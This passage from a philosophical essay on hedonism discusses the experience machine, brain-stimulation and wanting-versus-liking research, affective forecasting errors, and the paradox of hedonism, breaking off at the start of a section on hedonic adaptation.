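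Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who are sympathetic to hedonism, suspect that moral judgement affects people's answers here too. A real novelist gives pleasure to readers and a real scientist may save lives, while the person in the machine helps nobody. The worry is reasonable, but Crisp's example is easy to change to avoid it. If the real novelist's only manuscript burned before anyone read it, many people would still think it was better for her to have written it than to have dreamed that she did.

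The objection that choosing the real life means giving up no pleasure applies less to Lin than to Rowland. It explains why someone nearly certain of hedonism would *choose* the real life, but Lin asks which life is better, and such a person should answer that the two are probably equally good. Most people who consider the comparison don't say that. But a comparison of equally pleasant lives can't show how much better reality makes a life, so it doesn't settle whether a very happy life in a machine would be better than an ordinary one outside.

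Ordinary judgements about wellbeing may be closer to hedonism than people's refusal to enter the experience machine suggests. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested how people apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life". For every term, people's judgements depended far more on a person's psychological condition than on external circumstances. People might therefore refuse the machine for themselves and still describe someone inside it as doing well. If so, their refusals are better evidence about what they want than about what they think is good for a person.

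### Whether valuing reality pays

Hedonists have another explanation, which doesn't assume that anyone misunderstood the story. Matthew Silverstein argues that people want contact with reality because wanting it has usually made them happier. People who keep track of the facts avoid nasty surprises, while pursuing happiness too directly tends not to work. Over time, these results strengthen the desire for reality and weaken the desire for happiness itself. People's intuitions about wellbeing follow their desires, so they come to feel that the machine would be bad for them.

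This may well be how people acquire the desire, but explaining where a desire came from does not explain what it is a desire for. Someone who started drinking coffee to stay awake may now want it for the taste. If years of reward have left people wanting real friends for their own sake, psychological hedonism is false. Silverstein's explanation, nearly all of which Butler could have accepted, can help only hedonism about wellbeing.

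Even there the explanation is incomplete. Bramble, who defends hedonism elsewhere, asks how a desire for reality in one's own life becomes the feeling that reality is good for people in general. He doubts that he has this desire himself, yet he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in would not be best for anyone. As with Crisp's appeal to hunter-gatherers, a hedonist also has to explain why the intuition that pleasure is good is any more trustworthy. Silverstein thinks the desire for happiness may be a response to something really valuable, but a defender of reality can say the same about the desire for real friends.

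## Producing pleasure directly in the brain

When Nozick described his imaginary tank in 1974, psychologists had been rewarding animals with electric current to the brain for twenty years. Olds and Milner (1954) first reported the effect, in rats, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Norgren (2015) explains in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that they found it by accident. James Olds, who was new to brain surgery, missed his target in the midbrain and put the first rat's electrode in the forebrain. The rat kept returning to the place where Olds had switched on the current.

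Olds then starved the rat for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway down one of them. In his account, reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds* page, the rat always stopped for the stimulation and never reached the food. Another rat could stimulate itself by pressing a lever, and did so about every five seconds. When Olds turned off the current, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

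*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports more extreme behaviour in later experiments. With electrodes in the best places, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, enduring far more painful shocks than hungry rats would for food. Olds wondered whether the small box was just making them press compulsively, so he also tested rats in a maze. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day but only 12 on the fourth, so they seemed to remember the current and want it.

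According to Norgren, psychologists at the time took reward to mean pleasure. The standard theory held that a reward only reduced a drive such as hunger, but Olds thought his results favoured the older hedonist view that animals act to gain pleasure as well as to escape pain. He was right that the rats weren't just reducing a drive, but his experiments couldn't show how the stimulation felt to them.

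### What patients did and said

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in people's brains in 1950. Most of his subjects came from the back wards of the state mental hospital. The best known, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 stimulated his septal region, an area in the forebrain, 1,200 times in three hours. B-19 protested whenever Heath took the device away. He said he felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

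As that title indicates, Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation. He hired a prostitute and stimulated B-19's brain while the two had sex. He later claimed a lasting success, which other researchers doubt. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. He depended on Heath for the current and may have told Heath what he thought Heath wanted to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into the data. Yet Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, found that nearly all published accounts of the Tulane research praised it for almost twenty years. Sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

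Other patients' reports were less blissful. In HedWeb's excerpt from *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for seventeen weeks. His favourite button, also connected to the septal region, made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it regardless of how it felt. Heath concluded in 1963, in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, that patients would stimulate some regions at high rates for reasons other than pleasure.

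*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a similar case from ordinary medicine. A 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain found that it produced erotic sensations. She turned it up to three-quarters of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength, but the bursts never gave her an orgasm. According to the case report, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Brain implant results in non-stop self-stimulation* (2008), she used the stimulator compulsively despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. She presumably got some pleasure from it, but she and the man with narcolepsy both seem to have kept expecting something better.

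### Wanting and liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think reward has two parts that depend on partly different brain systems. Liking is the pleasure in having a reward. Wanting is the pull toward it. Cues often trigger wanting, which can occur without conscious craving. Someone who smells bread usually both wants it and likes it, so separating the two takes an unusual experiment.

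To measure liking, the experimenters need a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard an animal works, so they use its facial reactions to taste. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar movements. The experimenter runs a solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to do anything to taste it, then films its reactions and counts them frame by frame. Measuring how much a rat chooses to eat would be easier, but *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that a rat has to want food before it will approach and eat it.

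In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge and his colleagues tested this by destroying rats' dopamine connections. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that after losing 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant areas, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. Their facial reactions were not a fixed reflex, since the rats gaped at a sweet taste after training that put them off it, and a drug that makes food more palatable increased their liking of another.

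Raising dopamine increased wanting but still did not change liking. Rats worked harder for food and ate more of it, but their faces showed no extra pleasure. Drugs that suppress dopamine also make people want rewards less without making them like them less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. These ratings matter because a rat could in principle lick without feeling anything.

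The rats without dopamine are also awkward for Heathwood's theory that a taste is pleasant if the person tasting it wants that very taste, because the rats seemed to find sugar pleasant yet wanted nothing. Heathwood could reply that an animal can be in favour of a taste without being moved to get more of it, but that makes his broad notion of wanting even harder to distinguish from liking.

### Seeking something without enjoying it

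Animals will go to great lengths for brain stimulation. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts an unpublished story about a macaque that would not let go of the device that delivered it. The experimenter couldn't prise the device loose, so a mechanic at the air-force base rigged up an aeroplane's landing-gear motor to pull it away. The monkey's grip is evidence of how much it wanted the current, but not of how much pleasure it felt.

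An experiment that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting what hurts" shows that an animal can compulsively seek something without getting pleasure from it. Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. When experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and motivation, each time a rat came near the rod, the rat kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. The shocks remained unpleasant, and the stimulation doesn't increase liking. Pairing the same stimulation with sugar made rats pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine had the opposite effect.

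Other experimenters studied cocaine users, who, unlike these rats, could answer questions about their choices. The users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients crave their dopamine medication and visit several neurologists to get more, though they don't necessarily like it any better than other patients do.

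A psychological hedonist might say that people in the grip of a craving are seeking relief from it, or expect a pleasure that doesn't come. This must often be true, since withdrawal is miserable and many addicts still enjoy their drugs. But it doesn't fit the cocaine users, who felt no effect and expected none. At most, a hedonist could keep the claim for considered desires, such as a wish to visit Paris, and admit that cues can move people who expect no pleasure. Hedonists about wellbeing can admit this without giving up their view, but they can't judge what people enjoy by what they pursue most eagerly. An engineer would make the same mistake by treating a machine's persistent pursuit of its reward signal as a sign of enjoyment.

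### Where liking can be increased

Researchers have found a few places in the brain where a tiny injection of the right drug increases liking. One takes up roughly a quarter of a subregion of the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain. Others are in the nearby ventral pallidum, two areas of the cortex and the brainstem. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, added another, in a part of the forebrain that receives signals about smells. They injected each of three drugs there in 13 rats, then gave the rats a weak sugar solution. The drugs raised liking reactions to between 173% and 198% of the number after a dummy injection. One of the drugs, which acts on the same receptors as morphine, cut liking reactions to 61% when injected a millimetre or two to the side.

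These sites make it doubtful that Olds had found the brain's pleasure centres. In an early experiment he placed 76 electrodes more or less at random, and rats sought stimulation at 36 of them. That is far too many for a handful of tiny sites, but about what one would expect if he was activating the wanting system. Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes that system as large and robust, and the liking system as small and fragile. If Heath's electrodes also mostly activated the wanting system, that would explain why a patient might press a thousand times and still feel that the best was about to come.

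It probably doesn't explain everything. Current can spread along nerve fibres, and Murata and Berridge saw signs that activating one liking site activates others, so an electrode that missed all of them might still have caused some pleasure. Modern deep brain stimulation, which doctors use mainly to treat movement disorders, also seems able to lift people's mood. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became abnormally elated and preoccupied with sex when his doctors set the stimulator to three volts or more. Both effects subsided at one volt. Elation usually feels good, but because his mood and his desires rose together, we can't tell from this case how much of the change was pleasure.

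The sugar experiments are easier to interpret. The rats liked the solution nearly twice as much although it was exactly as sweet as before, so pleasure can be increased without improving its object. But the drugs caused no liking reactions before the sugar arrived. They added pleasure to a taste that was already there. This is roughly what Broad and Duncker would have predicted, since they thought that hedonic tone always belongs to some other experience. The result supports their view only weakly, because the test can't detect a good mood, as a rat that felt very good with nothing in its mouth would have no particular reason to lick its lips.

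### Drug euphoria and tolerance

Heroin produces intense pleasure without a pleasant stimulus such as sugar. The injection isn't pleasant in itself, and the drug works even in someone who has nothing to be pleased about, so this pleasure seems to lack an object, if any pleasure does.

The high from opioids also seems not to come from dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, discuss a study in which heroin gave dependent users a euphoric high, but brain scans detected no change in dopamine. In another study, morphine did raise dopamine, but the people with the largest rises reported less of a high. Robinson and Berridge suspect that the heroin study missed a real increase, because the scans are insensitive and the users had taken methadone, another opioid, the day before. They argue that dopamine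 drives the craving for opioids, but they don't attribute the high to it. Opioids can produce pleasure more directly, by acting on the liking site in the nucleus accumbens.

Drug euphoria is good evidence that pleasure can occur without its usual causes. It is weaker evidence that pleasantness can occur by itself, since a high, like other euphoria, comes with bodily feelings. The pleasure a drug gives depends partly on who takes it. In one study, adults who had suffered childhood trauma liked morphine more than other people did.

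A drug's effect may decline with repeated use, though, which is called tolerance. One long-standing explanation is that the brain opposes the drug. Suppose, for illustration, that a dose produces 10 units of pleasure and the brain's reaction takes away 2, leaving 8. If repeated use strengthens the reaction to 7, the same dose yields only 3. Because the reaction outlasts the drug, the user feels 7 units worse than normal when the drug wears off, until the reaction fades too.

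Withdrawal from opioids and alcohol fits this account well, but there is surprisingly little objective evidence that the euphoria itself declines. People take larger doses as they become addicted, perhaps to recover a fading high, but Robinson and Berridge point out that users may instead have become tolerant to the unpleasant or disabling effects that had kept their doses down. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it "remained high and stable".

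Olds's rats pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation at the same rate for an hour a day over several months. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, showed no sign of having had enough even when they could press all day and night. With electrodes farther forward in the brain, one rat that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session made only 1,000 presses in 24 hours when the lever was always available. A steady rate of pressing shows that the rats kept wanting the current, but it doesn't show that they developed no tolerance to any pleasure it gave, because nobody measured whether they continued to like it, or ever had.

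Wanting can even grow. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues, and this can persist for years after they stop. Robinson and Berridge use this to explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over, sometimes without expecting to enjoy the drug much. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* criticizes this explanation as incomplete because it leaves out whatever normally restrains such urges, but accepts that wanting can increase while liking levels off or falls. Even if the drinkers in the ten-year study enjoyed each drink as much as ever, a hedonist would have to subtract the bad mornings and the other pleasures they gave up to keep drinking.

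## Why sought-after pleasures disappoint

People who finally get something they have wanted for years are often less pleased than they hoped. The chemist, for example, might discover her element and a month later be in much the same mood as before. She may have overestimated how much the discovery would please her. She may have enjoyed the search, which is now over. Or she may have been so anxious to enjoy her triumph that she spoiled it by constantly checking how she felt. People often confuse these explanations, but they call for different remedies. If she predicted badly, she needs a better forecast, and if she misses the search, she needs another project. Aiming at pleasure caused the trouble only if she was watching herself too closely.

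### Mistaken forecasts

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. The impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that people who overestimate the pleasure of a new car may be better off spending the money on something else.

One cause of the bias is focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much we will think about an event and underestimate how much other events will affect us. A football fan who imagines the week after a big win thinks about the game and forgets the deadlines at work. In an experiment that Wilson and his colleagues published in 2000, college football fans made less extreme predictions if they first considered what else they would be doing in the days after the game, though they still overestimated its effect.

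Another cause applies only to bad events. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues argue in *Immune Neglect* (1998) that people have a "psychological immune system" that includes habits such as explaining away a failure or deciding that a former lover was never right for them. These habits work best when people don't notice them, so people fail to allow for them when predicting how they will feel. Because the habits reduce only bad feelings, neglecting them should make people overestimate how long a failure will hurt, but not how long a success will please.

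The best-known study in that paper is about tenure, a permanent academic job. At the University of Texas, 33 assistant professors predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in general at various times up to ten years after getting or being denied tenure. Gilbert and his colleagues compared these predictions with the happiness reported by 47 people who had got tenure there in the previous ten years and 20 who had been denied it.

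| Outcome and time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, up to 5 years ago | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Failed to get tenure, up to 5 years ago | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, 6 to 10 years ago | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Failed to get tenure, 6 to 10 years ago | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The professors expected tenure to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. The actual difference was about 0.5, which may be due to chance. Their predictions for the later years were roughly right. But only seven people had failed to get tenure in the previous five years, and only a third of the assistant professors returned the questionnaire. The professors who most dreaded failure may also have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have been the ones who minded least.

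People who had recently got tenure were 0.66 points less happy than the assistant professors expected to be after getting it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Two other studies in the paper found no such disappointment. Single students predicted that their happiness would average 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students in relationships reported averages of 5.91 or 5.71, depending on how long they had been together. Texans who voted for George Bush as governor were about as happy a month after he won as they had expected to be. Across the three studies, the average size of the bias, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for bad events and between 0.02 and 0.12 for good ones. The research therefore supports the claim that failures hurt less than people fear much more strongly than the claim that successes disappoint them.

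### California

*Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998) suggests a larger error about something many people want, living in California. Schkade and Kahneman recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in California. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5. Others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

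The students who rated their own lives gave an average of 2.79, and after adjustment for demographic differences, California and the Midwest differed by only 0.01. Yet Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California than in the Midwest, and Californians predicted a difference of 0.64. Both groups were right that Californians liked their climate better, with a difference of 4 points in satisfaction with winter weather. But students in both regions rated climate as less important to their wellbeing than job prospects, money or social life.

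Schkade and Kahneman call this mistake a focusing illusion. Anyone who compares California with Ohio will think about the weather, but people who live in either place seldom think about it when they judge their lives. Other researchers had produced a similar effect by asking students how happy they were and how many dates they had gone on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did.

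Nobody in the California study moved, and the students were predicting someone else's satisfaction, so the study does not directly show that people who move there are disappointed. It also measured life satisfaction rather than affect. A sunny January afternoon might please a Californian every time without changing how she rates her life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman doubt that people ever get fully used to being cold and wet. If they are right, Californians may be getting some extra pleasure that the ratings don't measure, and a hedonist would have to count it.

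### Miswanting

In a chapter published in 2000, Gilbert and Wilson used the word "miswanting" for wanting something one will not like. People who miswant something wrongly expect to enjoy it, unlike the cocaine users who pressed a button without expecting to feel anything.

Someone can overestimate a pleasure without miswanting it. Suppose the chemist expects 9 units of pleasure from her discovery and 6 from spending the same time at the beach, but would actually get 6 from the discovery and 4 from the beach. She overestimates both by half but still chooses the better one. Her choice would be a mistake only if the beach would have given her more than 6. To show that the impact bias leads people to pursue the wrong things, researchers therefore have to compare forecasts for several options, not just show that one forecast was too high.

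In a 2003 paper, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied university students whom a lottery had assigned to different houses. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one, but a year later those in the undesirable houses were about as happy as the others. They had thought too much about buildings and locations, which differed between the houses, and too little about the company of their housemates, which was good in nearly all of them.

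### Whether the question creates the bias

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the earlier question to mean how happy they will be when they think about the event. If so, the predictions and the later reports measure different things.

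In one study, 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election predicted how happy they would be if Obama won, both in general and about his victory. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 out of 9 for their general happiness and 7.50 for their happiness about his victory. McCain's supporters also gave nearly the same answer to both questions. After the election, students who reported their general happiness were much less elated or miserable than they had predicted, while those who reported how they felt about Obama's victory had predicted it well. The correlation between predictions and reports was 0.30 for the first group and 0.89 for the second.

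In another study, at least three-quarters of the people who answered the general question said they had understood it to be about the event. Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent this misunderstanding. They asked students how happy they would be about their exam grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then asked how happy they would be in general after the exam. This made the predictions more moderate. For example, predicted happiness after an unexpectedly good grade fell from 8.44 to 7.38 out of 9.

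Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the results of these experiments had other possible explanations, but they mainly criticized Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis of earlier forecasting studies. They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them, misclassifying and miscoding others, and pooling conditions designed to have opposite effects. For studies that asked people about an event immediately after it happened, Levine and colleagues had found no overestimation on average, whereas Wilson and Gilbert calculated an average overestimation of half a standard deviation.

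Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected most of the recoding and argued that the overall pattern held even with it. People still predicted their feelings about an event, or immediately after it, more accurately than their feelings in general some time later. In their new experiment, people read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. The average prediction was 4.92 on a 9-point scale. People who had just finished the story gave an average of 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The average was 3.41 after a few questions about the story, such as how well written it was, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video.

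Both sides therefore agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings in general. A hedonist should care more about this error than about whether people can predict how they will feel when they think about the event. Someone may be delighted by her tenure whenever she thinks about it and still get little pleasure from it, because she rarely does. But Levine and colleagues make a good case that people know more about how events will affect their feelings than they appear to, and that some of the published errors are only misunderstandings.

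### Five years later

A German survey avoids the problem because its questions don't mention any event. Every year from 1991 to 2004, respondents rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted how satisfied they would be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared people's predictions in the first interview after a major event with their satisfaction five years later, allowing for each person's usual optimism or pessimism.

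Newly widowed people underestimated their later satisfaction by 0.63 points on average. Widowhood had initially lowered their satisfaction by 1.24 points, and most of this loss had disappeared after three years, so they failed to foresee about half of their recovery. People who had lost their jobs or become disabled were also too pessimistic, while newlyweds were too optimistic. People who had separated or divorced showed no reliable error in either direction.

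The result for newlyweds is probably the best evidence from everyday life that people overestimate the lasting benefits of something they wanted. But the evidence is limited, because the newlyweds made their predictions after the wedding and some may not have expected to divorce. Odermatt and Stutzer think at least part of the error comes from failing to foresee how much people get used to being married.

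People seem to predict their feelings on ordinary days fairly well. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck and colleagues asked 209 people to predict their feelings for the coming week and each coming day, and asked another 69 to predict how they would feel during unpleasant events they were expecting. Both groups could tell which days or events would make them feel better or worse than usual. Few people marry or come up for tenure often enough to learn from their mistaken predictions, whereas they get plenty of practice with ordinary days.

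### When the striving ends

Even someone who predicted the pleasure of success perfectly might still miss the pursuit. Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German philosopher, had a bleak explanation of why success disappoints in *The World as Will and Representation*:

1. To want something is to lack it, and lacking it is painful.
2. Getting it removes the pain, and this relief is all that satisfaction amounts to.
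3. Someone who has nothing left to want is soon bored.
4. Therefore life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom.

He remarked that once people had put all their torments into hell, they had nothing left for heaven except boredom.

Not all pleasure is relief, since the smell of a bakery can please someone who isn't hungry. Wanting isn't always painful either. People buy crosswords because they enjoy solving them, and would feel cheated if the grid were already full. Both points count against Schopenhauer's view that pleasure is only relief from the pain of wanting, but the second also helps explain disappointment. If the chemist's search was miserable, finding the element should be a great relief. But if she enjoyed the search, finding the element ends something she liked, and she may be worse off until she finds another problem.

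Mill had a similar worry when he was twenty. In his *Autobiography*, he describes asking himself whether he would be happy if all the social reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. He was troubled partly by the thought that if everyone were free and comfortable, life's pleasures might stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to sustain them. But he hadn't achieved any of his aims, so this was another forecast of how he would feel, made while he was depressed.

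Studies that follow people as they pursue their goals only partly support this idea. In 2015, Hannah Klug and Günter Maier combined the results of 85 studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between success in pursuing goals and subjective wellbeing. The correlation was stronger when the studies measured progress towards a goal than when they measured reaching it. This would make sense if people enjoy getting closer to a goal more than having reached it. But happy people may also make faster progress, or be more inclined to think they are making progress.

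The kind of goal people achieve seems to matter too. Christopher Niemiec, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci followed 147 graduates from their first to their second year after college. Those who got closer to goals such as personal growth and good relationships became psychologically healthier. Those who got closer to wealth, fame or an attractive image did not, and they showed slightly more signs of distress. Schopenhauer's argument, by contrast, implies that every satisfied desire should lead to the same boredom.

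None of these studies measured how much people enjoyed striving for a goal and then followed their mood after they reached it, which would be the most direct test. In the tenure figures, people who had got tenure within the past five years were less happy than those who had got it earlier, as they might be if finding new goals took time. But the two groups were different people, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

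### The paradox of hedonism

Mill also concluded from his depression that people could attain happiness only by aiming at something else, such as the happiness of others, an art or a hobby. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. He still believed that happiness was the purpose of life.

Sidgwick named this the paradox of hedonism and stated it more cautiously. He thought a sensible person could still pursue pleasure but would stop thinking about that aim some of the time. In his example, a player may not care about winning before a game starts and may want only the excitement of the contest. But he won't get much excitement unless he comes to want to win while playing.

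Mill and Sidgwick describe different obstacles. Mill thought that examining one's happiness interrupts it, as Ryle later said of someone who turns from a joke to study her enjoyment. Sidgwick's point, which Butler had made about appetites, is that some pleasures depend on a desire for something other than pleasure. A player who never asks whether he is happy could still be bored because he doesn't care who wins. Experiments have mostly tested Mill's claim.

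Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein (2003) played people part of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which they chose because it is neither clearly cheerful nor clearly sad. They told some listeners to try to feel as happy as possible, and had some monitor their happiness during the music. Both groups ended up less happy than people who simply listened. The researchers also asked people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and later how the evening had gone. Those who had expected the most enjoyment and put the most effort into preparing tended to be the most disappointed.

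The New Year's Eve result is weaker evidence than it looks. Disappointment is the gap between what people expect and what they get, so people who expect the most can be disappointed the most. Someone who expected a 10 and got a 7 is more disappointed than someone who expected a 4 and got a 4, even though the first person enjoyed the evening more.

The music experiment doesn't have this problem, but a later one gave a different result. Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon (2013) used both Stravinsky and a cheerful piece by Aaron Copland. Among people who listened to Copland, those who tried to feel happier ended up in a better mood than those who didn't try. In a second experiment, participants listened to cheerful music over two weeks, and those who were trying to become happier reported larger gains in happiness. Participants may have reported what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear.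 Still, trying to feel happy may backfire mainly when the music isn't cheerful.

### Valuing happiness and worrying about it

Iris Mauss and her colleagues (2011) ran two studies to find out whether people who value happiness highly are less happy as a result. In the first, 59 women rated their agreement with statements about how important happiness was to them. Among women under little stress, those who valued happiness more had lower wellbeing and more symptoms of depression, but there was no such link among women under a lot of stress. Mauss and her colleagues suggest that people who are doing well expect to be happy and have nothing to blame when they aren't.

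This was only a correlation, and unhappy people have more reason to think about happiness. In the second study, the researchers tried to change how much women valued happiness. Of 69 female students, some read a made-up newspaper article about the benefits of being happy, and the others read a version that praised good judgement instead. Each then watched a sad film clip or a happy one, in which a figure skater wins a gold medal. Women who had read about happiness got less happiness from the happy clip than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The article made no difference to those who watched the sad clip.

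The experiment was small, with 69 women divided into four groups. It also doesn't show that paying attention to happiness caused the women's disappointment. The article may have raised their expectations, in which case their disappointment is more like that at the New Year's Eve parties than the effect Mill described of asking oneself whether one is happy.

The link between valuing happiness and being less happy has not appeared in every country studied. Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) found it in the United States but not in Germany, and in Russia and East Asia people who were more motivated to pursue happiness had higher wellbeing. Ford's team suggests this is because people there are more likely to pursue happiness by spending time with others. Maike Luhmann and colleagues (2016) found that the questionnaire from the 2011 study measured several attitudes, such as believing that happiness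 is extremely important and believing that something may be wrong with you if you don't feel happy. These attitudes were not all related to wellbeing in the same way.

Felicia Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) separated two of these attitudes using data from 1,815 people. Aspiring to happiness means regarding it as a very important goal. Concern about happiness means judging how happy one is and worrying that it isn't enough. People who aspired to happiness more did not have lower wellbeing, but people who were more concerned about it did, both at the time and later. Diaries suggested this was because the concerned people were more likely to feel bad about their own feelings when something good happened. For example, they might feel bad that they weren't enjoying the event as much as they thought they should.

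The study didn't change anyone's attitudes, so it can't rule out that some other trait, such as a general tendency to worry, causes both the concern and the lower wellbeing. But the strong version of the paradox, that wanting happiness is enough to reduce it, is hard to believe, because the people who aspired to happiness didn't have lower wellbeing.

### The hedonist's reply

Even if pursuing pleasure directly produces less of it, hedonism about wellbeing could still be true. As Heathwood points out, hedonism doesn't tell anyone what practical steps to take, or even imply that people should try to get pleasure. Insomniacs who try hard to fall asleep often keep themselves awake, but sleep is still good for them. The paradox is a reason to avoid pursuing pleasure directly only if pleasure is worth having.

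This reply succeeds, but if Sidgwick is right, the hedonist has to care about some things for their own sakes while believing that they are not good for her in themselves. That is easy enough in a game, since people can badly want to win at cards while knowing that it doesn't matter, but it is harder in a friendship. The philosopher Peter Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist" who doesn't think about pleasure when he is with his friends, but would change his way of life if he came to believe that another would make him happier. This might worry his friends, but his attitude is consistent, and he may have better friendships than someone who keeps track of how much pleasure he gets from them.

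The paradox of hedonism, that aiming at pleasure tends to make it harder to get, is a bigger problem for psychological hedonism than for ethical hedonism. A player who comes to want victory for its own sake wants something other than pleasure, even if he started playing only for fun. This contradicts the psychological hedonist's claim that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Sidgwick could accept the example because his hedonism was a claim about what is good, but Bentham could not, because he also thought that pleasure and pain govern everything we do.

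The evidence that people enjoy themselves more when they attend to what they are doing is stronger than the evidence that they must stop wanting to be happy. Matthew Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments how they felt, what they were doing and whether their minds were wandering. Their minds were wandering almost half the time, and they were less happy when this happened. Even when they were thinking about something pleasant, they were no happier than when they were concentrating on their activity. Low moods can make minds wander, but the timing of the answers suggested that the wandering usually came first. The researchers didn't ask whether people were thinking about their own happiness, so the study supports Mill only indirectly.

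People can also plan for pleasure without monitoring it. Lahnna Catalino, Sara Algoe and Barbara Fredrickson (2014) found that people who organised their days around activities they expected to enjoy had more pleasant feelings and were more satisfied with their lives. This is close to what Sidgwick recommended. Someone can sign up for a choir because she thinks it will make her happy, then spend the rehearsals thinking about the music.

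This evidence doesn't show that the thing a person attends to must be real or important. The happy film clip was a recording of someone else's skating victory, and people become absorbed in novels about characters who never existed. A machine that supplied an absorbing pursuit might therefore avoid the paradox, as long as its users cared how the pursuit turned out and didn't keep asking themselves whether they were enjoying it.

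## The evidence on hedonic adaptation

Drugs and electrodes can sometimes produce a pleasure without its usual object, and hedonic adaptation can remove a pleasure while its object remains. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances. Suppose the chemist's university rewards her discovery with a better laboratory, which delights her in March but leaves her indifferent by December. She has adapted if the laboratory is as good as ever, but not if she is indifferent because the equipment has broken down. Because duration counts in Bentham's sum, a hedonist needs to know which objects go on pleasing people.

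### Four ways of getting used to something

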